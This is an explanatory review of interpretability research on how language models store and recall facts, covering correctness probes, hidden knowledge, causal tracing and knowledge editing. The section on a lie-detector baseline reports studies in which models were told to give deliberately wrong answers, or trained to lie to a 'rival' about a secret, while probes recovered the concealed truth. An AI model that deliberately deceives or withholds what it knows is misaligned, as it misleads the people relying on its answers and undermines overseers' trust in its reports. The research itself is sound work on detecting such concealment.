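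Size alone does not remove the problem. Berglund and colleagues found no improvement on reverse questions as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, although they fine-tuned these models rather than training them from scratch. Follow-up work by Allen-Zhu and Li, with up to 20 million invented people and models of 1 billion parameters, found similar results when each person had only one biography.

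A model's earlier training has more effect on how well it handles different request forms. Jang and colleagues repeated their experiment with two larger models of similar size. After seeing only statements in both stages, Pythia-1.4B answered 4.0% of list entries, while Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3%. Random shifts during learning also helped Qwen more, raising its accuracy on "The capital of X:" from 48.2% to 72.2%. Jang and colleagues expect results to depend on what a model already knows about a request form. The leading models have seen vast numbers of lists, questions and dialogues, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that rewording had no clear effect on recent models.

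Popular facts also appear in many wordings and orders, as in the five shuffled biographies. The single-biography results are more relevant to facts that appear in only one or two documents. Even for those facts, the celebrity effect suggests that a model can learn from well-documented people how to store facts about obscure ones. Thousands of similar biographies may help a model store facts about an obscure footballer, but it may have no such help with an unusual kind of fact in an unusual document.

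Invented details are also unrelated by design, so a model can't infer a person's employer from their university. Real details are often related, which gives a large model more ways to reach an answer, including by guessing. A large model's higher score on real questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it stores facts more accessibly.

The difference is largest for reverse questions. GPT-5 answered them for most of the WikiProfile facts it had stored, while the models trained on invented facts answered almost none. The most likely reason is that ordinary text states many facts in both orders. Researchers could check this by counting how often each order occurs. Berglund and colleagues suggest starting with two older models, GPT-J and BLOOM. Other researchers have already located the mentions of people, places and things in the training text of both models.

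## Reading knowledge from internal states

If no question or cue gets a model to state a real fact, we can't tell from its answers whether its weights store that fact. Probes, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used on their biographies, may help because they use hidden states instead of answers. A *correctness probe* uses a hidden state that the model computes after reading a question and a proposed answer to predict whether the answer is right.

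### Training a correctness probe

A researcher first collects questions with known answers and pairs each one with a right answer and a wrong one. The model processes every pair, and the researcher saves a hidden state from one layer. The probe is usually a short formula that multiplies each number in the hidden state, h, by its own weight, w, and adds a constant, b:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

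The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The researcher then tests the probe on questions about other facts. Such a simple formula has little capacity to work out answers by itself.

Suppose a model keeps answering "The Stone Roses" to the Boardwalk question, but the probe scores "Oasis" above the Stone Roses and every other plausible band. If the probe's training did not include the concert and nothing in the wording of the names reveals the answer, the information must have come from the model's weights, and the fact counts as stored. This would be evidence of recognition but not of recall, since "Oasis" was part of the input.

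What a probe learns depends on its training examples. Many researchers train probes on answers a model generates, marked right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe trained this way may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, because the right answers come mostly from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones mostly from questions it can't. That doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

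They therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and took that answer as the correct example. To get an incorrect example, they sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, until the model made an error. They did not check whether choosing examples this way improved the probe.

### Scoring a model by how it ranks answers

The ranking definition of knowledge works with any method of scoring answers, including a probe. For one question,

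K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The full definition averages K over every rewording of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the right answer scores higher than the wrong one in every pair and 0 otherwise.

Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities and *internal* if it can also use hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one. They compared a probe with three external scores:

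- *Answer probability:* the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- *Length-adjusted probability:* the same product, adjusted so that answers with more tokens are not at a disadvantage.
- *P(True):* the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B), and take the probability of A relative to B.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There are two right answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer to rank.

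| Answer | Answer probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

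By answer probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", and K falls to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo" higher than two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but a tie doesn't count as a win. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K and K* are both 1.

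The probe's scores are low, however, and a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. K depends only on how the probe ranks the answers, so a perfect K does not mean the probe would accept the right answer if it were the only one given.

### What three models ranked correctly but did not say

The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each question has one clear correct answer among many candidates, whereas a question about a capital city has only about 200 possible answers.

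For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. They added the dataset's answer whenever the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. Another model graded the answers, and a manual check of 1,080 grades found that it was more than 99% accurate. Because the work was expensive, they used only one wording of each question.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

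P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it worked especially well for Llama, which is why Llama's gap is small. Much of what the model doesn't generate therefore appears in its output when someone shows it the answer and asks whether it is correct. The model can recognize this knowledge more easily than recall it, and the study's definition doesn't count it as hidden.

The remaining gap depends on how good the external scores are. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) used only an instruction. A better instruction might reduce the gap, as might a combination of all three external scores trained on the same labelled questions.

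For 56% of questions, none of the answers sampled from the models was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where sampling had failed. In 7.2% of all questions, this happened even though the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

Luck cannot explain this. The models had produced more than 200 different wrong answers to each question about spouses, so a random order would put the right answer first less than once in 200 questions. Marking errors could explain some cases, since one wrong mark can change K* from 0 to 1, but probably not most.

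The probe was much less useful for improving answers. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of questions right. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable one. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of questions, so the probe chose a wrong answer for nearly half of the questions where a right one was available. Adding the dataset's answer to the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The researchers did not report how P(True), the strongest external score, did at this task.

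Even a perfect ranking, like a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, doesn't show that the model has a stored link from the B58 bus to its maker. A model that reads "Volvo Buses" can instead recall facts about the company and find the B58 among them.

### Information the model may not use

A probe can detect information in a model's hidden states that plays no part in the model's answer. Ruscio and Thompson tested a probe on questions where the model ranked a wrong first token above the right one. The probe read the middle layers and ranked the right token against the first tokens of other answers of the same kind. It put the right token first in 27% to 31% of these failures. A probe with the same design, trained on randomly chosen answers labeled as right, did so in 10% to 15%, so a probe can reach a good part of the raw figure without any information about the fact.

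The paper also uses two other methods of reading the middle layers. Each of the three methods found the right token in a substantial share of failures, but often in different ones. All three found it in only 10% to 16% of failures, so a single probe is a poor basis for saying which particular facts a model has stored.

When a model fails to give the right answer, being able to read that answer in the middle of the network evidently doesn't mean the model was close to selecting it. Ruscio and Thompson paired failures in which the right answer was readable with failures in which it wasn't, with the right token about equally far behind in both. They then strengthened that token in the final hidden state. With one of their reading methods, the right token came first less often when the answer was readable in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was clear in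 only five.

This objection weakens claims about recall more than claims about storage. If the weights supplied the information and the model failed to use it, then the model stored the fact but failed to recall it. But repairing that failure requires knowing whether the model can ever use the information, which a probe can't show. Causal tracing is better suited to this because it changes hidden states and observes the effect on the answer.

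### Uncertainty, familiarity and truth

A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct may instead be detecting how much the model knows about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues found evidence of this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), where they divided wrong answers into two kinds. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an *associated* error, because the model's weights link Obama strongly to that city, while saying that an obscure person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is an *unassociated* error. The researchers distinguished the two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the person's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed.

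They then tested how well various measures separated right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
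| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes mostly detected whether the model was recalling something about the subject, true or false. Page views detect unassociated errors nearly as well, without any information from the model. A high AUC on a mixed set of questions may therefore reflect little more than the probe's ability to distinguish famous people from obscure ones.

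*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can do well on these tests by detecting that a question mentions 2025, without detecting whether the model knows the answer. The paper therefore counts a probe's performance as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier given just the features of the question.

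K avoids most of this because it compares answers to a single question. The subject's fame and the question's date are the same for every answer, so they can't affect the ranking. Gekhman and colleagues similarly argue that a model may detect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, but that ranking all the plausible answers correctly is much harder without knowing the fact. The models themselves also generated the wrong answers in their study, so these included errors of association, such as BMW for the Volvo B58.

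### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) question the need for probes in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises given. Half of the conclusions were valid. Each of the others contained one change, such as an added "not", that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A probe trained on arguments with other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

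Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the output. The researchers subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" just before it answered. This difference, or *margin*, was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.887). The model said "yes" to everything because every margin was above zero, the point at which the answer would change to "no". On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

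Moving the threshold alone corrected much of the behaviour. When Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using some of the logical structures and tested it on the others, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by moving the margins towards zero while largely preserving their order. In larger models of the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01.

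They go further than their evidence when they conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their main task requires no stored fact, since the prompt contains everything needed to judge an argument's conclusion. Part of the probe's success also came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe still reached 0.82 when they removed the premises. They also tested a task without such clues, in which the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a few moves. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the probe detected information that the margin largely missed.

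A shifted threshold also cannot explain a higher K. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change their order, and K depends only on that order. In the Volvo example, Gemma rated four of the six answers above 0.9 on P(True), which resembles Qwen's tendency to answer "yes", but a stricter threshold wouldn't help because any threshold that accepted "Volvo" at 0.926 would also accept "BMW" at 0.941 and "BMW Group" at 0.980.

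P(True) is the same kind of measure as the margin, since it depends only on how strongly the model favours A over B. *Inside-Out* therefore already includes the comparison that Villuri and colleagues ask for, and the probe outperformed P(True) in every combination of model and relation.

Another of their findings raises a doubt about P(True). When they told the models to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, the larger models sometimes confused the letters' meanings. With "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins had an AUC of 0.03, which is almost perfectly reversed. P(True) also uses letters, although it pairs them more naturally, with "A" for correct. The models can't have reversed these letters often, because P(True) was the best external score. But if they confused them for some answers, the probe's lead would be partly an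 effect of the format. Repeating the test with "yes" and "no" would show how much the format matters.

### Clues in the text of the answer

Even when the answers being compared are all to the same question, their text can contain clues about which are correct. Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions in their own words and trained probes to predict which were correct. A classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well as the probes or better. When the conclusions were marked carefully, the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so many errors were easy to spot from the text.

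The answers in the *Inside-Out* study were mostly short names, which leaves fewer clues of this kind, but the Volvo example contains one. Both right answers include the word "Volvo", which appears in the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also score 8/8. The rule could work for other questions too, because many products carry their maker's name and many married people share a surname.

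The training set may have given the probe another clue. Each right example was a greedy answer that exactly matched the name in the dataset, while each wrong one was sampled at a high temperature, which sometimes produces odd or untidy text, so a probe could learn to score tidy names higher. In the cases where the model never sampled the right answer, that answer came from the dataset and all the other candidates came from the model, so a probe that favoured the dataset's style would have scored the right answer higher.

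This could have inflated the 9% figure, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. The model's wrong answers include many tidy names of real people and companies, and the right answer had to score higher than all of them. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with scores based on the model's output, but not with a classifier that saw only the text of the question and answers. Adding that classifier would settle the question and take little work, because the answers already exist.

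Other comparisons of probes with predictions from text alone have had mixed results. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports probes that predict, among other things, whether a model's second attempt at an answer will be right. A classifier using 202 features of the text, including word choice and length, was barely better than guessing at the same predictions, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.59. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same question. On one set of logic problems, readers given only the text did as well as the probe, but the set had only 73 pairs.

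The signal of correctness that a probe detects may also come from different sources for different facts. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, the signal depends mainly on information passing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks the knowledge, the signal comes mainly from patterns in the answer it has written. If so, a probe's average score mixes evidence of stored facts with evidence about style, and style affects the score most for facts the model may not have stored.

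As a further check, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewords true and false statements so that they keep their meaning but look less like ordinary training text. It concludes that models' internal representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to that text. A probe that fails after a rewording has the same weakness as a question that works in only one form. The *Inside-Out* study used a single wording, so it did not test for this weakness.

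### Probes and multiple-choice errors

Probes can also predict which option in a multiple-choice question is right. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), Park, Pyun and Jo trained such probes on 11 benchmarks and compared their accuracy with the models'. The table shows how many percentage points the probes scored above or below the models.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
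|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The probes had a large advantage on misconceptions and stereotypes, but almost none on most of the benchmarks that mainly test knowledge. Park and colleagues suggest that on misconceptions and stereotypes, models tend to give a definite answer even when they shouldn't. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions in the stereotype benchmarks. Llama chose it in 13% to 27% of cases and the probes in 38% to 51%. But a probe can learn from its training labels that "undetermined" is often right, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with the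 benchmark.

The researchers then adjusted the hidden states so that the model's choice followed the probe. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The layers they changed therefore affect the answer, but the model may not already have had all of the information, because the adjustment also passes on whatever the probe learned from the labels. When Qwen had to answer in its own words, the gain was only 2.5 points.

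Because the gaps on factual questions are near zero, we should expect to find little hidden knowledge about them when the options are visible. The *Inside-Out* results are compatible with this because they concern rarer facts and answers that the model evaluates one at a time.

### A baseline from facts the model doesn't know

If a probe relies on clues in the text, it should also work on facts the model has never stored. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses this idea with a method borrowed from police work. In that method, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

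The model version, called the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), starts with multiple-choice questions that the model can answer. For each question, it subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right option. It averages these differences to get a direction, and on a new question it picks the option whose hidden state lies furthest along that direction. Ten known questions are enough to find a useful direction, so the probe has little opportunity to learn facts from its own training.

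Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. PIR still found the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions that the models couldn't reliably answer even when they tried, its accuracy was 28% to 40%, where guessing would give 25%. Clues in the wording should have helped with both groups of questions, so they explain at most a small part of PIR's success. In a separate test with Gemma 2 9B, a method that used only the text of the options found 30% of the answers the model was concealing, while PIR found 82%.

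Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the direction. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's accuracy is, although most attempts did not make Gemma choose the wrong option.

PIR's main success is with deliberate withholding rather than recall failures, because the models could answer all of the "known" questions when they tried. Its baseline is more relevant to recall failures. The models failed each baseline question at least once while trying, though some of the facts may well be stored. PIR found the right option for only a few more of these questions than guessing would. Like the multiple-choice results, this suggests that once a model has seen the options, its hidden states reveal only a little more than its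 answers do.

A low score is hard to interpret. PIR's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 85% to 39%, close to the baseline, after training meant to remove that knowledge from Gemma. Dingeto notes that PIR can't distinguish erased facts from facts the model never had. A probe may also fail because its training examples left its task ambiguous. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu trained a model to report a secret number truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally ranked almost every case with the rival the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.006. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they did contain the information.

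## Tracing how a fact is recalled inside the network

A probe can find an answer in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the computation while it runs and measure the effect on the answer. They may damage a hidden state and then restore it, swap in a hidden state from another run, or block one token from attending to another.

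These experiments distinguish the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens, called *attention*, from the part that processes each token separately, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Both add their results to the token's hidden state:

new state = old state + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

### Restoring a damaged answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, which runs a model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the normal run, the model answers "Seattle" and the researchers save every hidden state. In the damaged run, they add random noise to the tokens of the name, and the model usually fails. They then repeat the damaged run but put back one saved state:

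effect of a state = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.40 (an invented figure), that state's effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the probability the noise had removed.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring an MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject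 and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out this process in more detail in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", for which the correct completion is "Apple".

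As the model processes "Music", the last token of the name, its layers add information about the company. The researchers observed this by converting hidden states into the tokens the model would rank highest if those states came from the final layer. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Removing the MLPs' contributions from ten early layers of GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention's cut it by less than 30%. The measure counts related words even when they are not true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

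The last token of the prompt must then receive both the relation ("is owned by") and information about the company. When Geva and colleagues blocked it from attending to the words outside the company's name, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking the name itself lowered it by up to 60%. They blocked five neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-J and nine in GPT-2. The effect of blocking the relation peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the name, so the last token seems to receive the relation first.

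Once the relation has arrived, attention can extract "Apple" from the information gathered at the name. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one of attention's contributions to the last token pointed most strongly to the answer. Blocking the name reduced that share to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own hidden state, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent item there.

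Attention seems to store some facts as well as retrieve them. It consists of many parallel units called *heads*. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked the name to the answer.

This account holds only partly for models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. The GPT and Llama models again showed the importance of early MLPs, but early attention mattered more in the Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Two of the methods gave conflicting results for Qwen. Restoring early attention had a large effect, but replacing its output with the damaged version barely reduced the recovery. Removing its output entirely supported the first result.

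Recall may also depend on several mechanisms whose contributions to the answer add up, according to earlier findings reviewed in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Where recall can fail

Geva and colleagues traced only correct answers, but their account suggests how recall can fail. If processing the name doesn't bring up the right fact, attention can't extract it. This probably happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on only one biography per person.

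A model can also receive information about the subject in a form that its early layers do not use. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared image-and-text models with the language models they were built on. The language models inside three LLaVA models used the early layers at the subject's position when given its name, but the LLaVA models did not use those layers when given a picture of it. They may therefore fail to recall a fact about a pictured subject that they could recall from its name. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used their early layers for both names and pictures.

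The request can also fail to trigger the extraction, as Jang and colleagues' list entries did. Finally, attention may extract the wrong association, which would explain why a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

### Names the model recognises

A model may also suppress an answer because the subject seems unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in hidden states that mark whether a model recognises an athlete, a film or another subject. Changing the states along these directions affected whether a chat model refused to answer. It also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a subject to the final token.

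In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its MLPs with a network of 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used this network to hypothesise which features activate or suppress others, then tested those links by strengthening or weakening features in Haiku itself.

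When a user asks Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to respond. The researchers asked which sport two people play and asked for a paper by each of two researchers:

| Name in the question | Usual response | Change to the "known answer" features | New response |
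|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Says it can't find him | Strengthened | Names an apparently random sport |
| Michael Jordan | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Josh Batson | Says it can't name a paper | Strengthened | Invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Names a well-known paper he didn't write | Weakened | Refuses |

The Karpathy case shows how a false answer can arise. The model could not name one of his papers, but his name still activated the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. The model then guessed something plausible for a deep-learning researcher.

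The model could also make the opposite error and refuse to answer even though its weights hold the answer. The Jordan experiment shows this is possible, because the model could name Jordan's sport until the researchers weakened the features. None of the examples in which the researchers left the features unchanged clearly shows this error. When they strengthened the features for Batson, the model invented an answer, so the experiment gives no evidence that it had stored any of his papers.

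This account of the mechanism is also incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They estimate their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it worked.

### Facts that arrive too late

A model can fail a question that depends on two facts even when it recalls each fact separately. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected questions like this that six models got wrong despite answering both parts correctly on their own.

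To find out when each model had identified Lennon, researchers took the hidden state of "Imagine" from each layer and inserted it into another prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever the state represented. When Lennon appeared, it was almost always in the early layers. Ono appeared later, at the last token of the question.

Because of this order, the model may identify Lennon only after it has passed the layers that can retrieve his wife's name. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into the same position at an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This gives the model a second pass through some of its layers without adding any facts.

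The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate answer (Lennon) first appeared, and the share of errors that back-patching could correct from each of two positions.

| Model | Layer, right answers | Layer, wrong answers | Errors corrected at "Imagine" | Errors corrected at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
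| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The recovery rates support the idea that the models had stored the facts but reached them in the wrong layers. But the test was lenient, because it counted an error as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, has 3,160. Some may have produced the right answer by chance. Applying back-patching to questions that rest on a fact the model doesn't know would show how often that happens.

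The evidence on timing is weaker. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later in the failures, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

Back-patching is impractical as a remedy because nobody knows in advance which layers to use. Biran and colleagues expect that having a model write out its reasoning would work far better. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model can process the name from the first layer.

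It can also be hard to tell from a correct answer how the model reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step of identifying the state. But they also found a parallel shortcut that skipped this step.

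### Where editing works

The explanation for these failures holds only if some layers can retrieve a fact and others can't. Meng and colleagues had tried to locate facts by editing them. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer to give the model a new association, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits usually carried over to reworded prompts, which they took as further evidence that the middle MLP layers store facts.

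Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit works best in the layer where causal tracing locates the fact, as it should if the fact is stored there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

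Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) concluded that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which hidden states carry information about the answer during one run. Editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer, and a strong enough change in one layer may override information from many others. Being able to change a fact by editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored it.

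### Whether a fact has one location

Another theory places each fact in a small group of *knowledge neurons*, individual units inside the MLPs. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether the same neurons support a fact when the wording changes. They took rewordings from ParaRel, identified the neurons that contributed most to each answer, and calculated:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

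Suppose three wordings each lead to ten neurons, and two of the neurons appear twice. That makes 28 different neurons, so consistency is 2/28, or 7%.

In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' consistency threshold under all three methods they used to find neurons, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. The threshold was low, and even the facts that counted as consistent in Llama 3 8B averaged scores of only 16% to 19%, compared with 3% for the others.

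Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons they had found for one wording. In Llama 3 8B, this hardly affected other wordings of inconsistent facts, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 1 is complete success, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but also doubled the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Even on the original wording, the method scored only 0.34 for inconsistent facts.

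Attention appears to select among these groups of neurons. When the researchers weakened the strongest attention links for one wording, activity fell in that wording's neurons but changed little in those for other wordings. They call their account *query localization* because the neurons involved depend on the query as well as the fact.

The evidence doesn't show that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each wording. All three methods of finding neurons build on the same mathematical technique, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Some of the neurons may also process the wording rather than hold the fact. In these models, the hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so if two wordings differ only after the subject's name, the hidden states at the name are identical. The model may therefore recall the same information at the name for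 both wordings and differ only in how it uses that information in later steps.

Newer experiments also suggest that recall is spread over many layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a small set of layers that had to process her name for the model to answer "German". To skip a layer, they inserted hidden states from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name in place of hers.

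These paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input as one. They skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. A layer on the path does not necessarily store the fact, since it may only convert the name's hidden state into a form that later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the puzzle about editing, because an edit can succeed at any necessary stage, wherever the fact is stored.

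The researchers also found an alternative path for more than 80% of facts in both models, usually through deeper layers. The depth of these paths depended partly on the method. When they stopped inserting states about Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. It is unclear whether the models use these paths in normal operation. If they do, blocking one path could make a component look unimportant because another path takes over.

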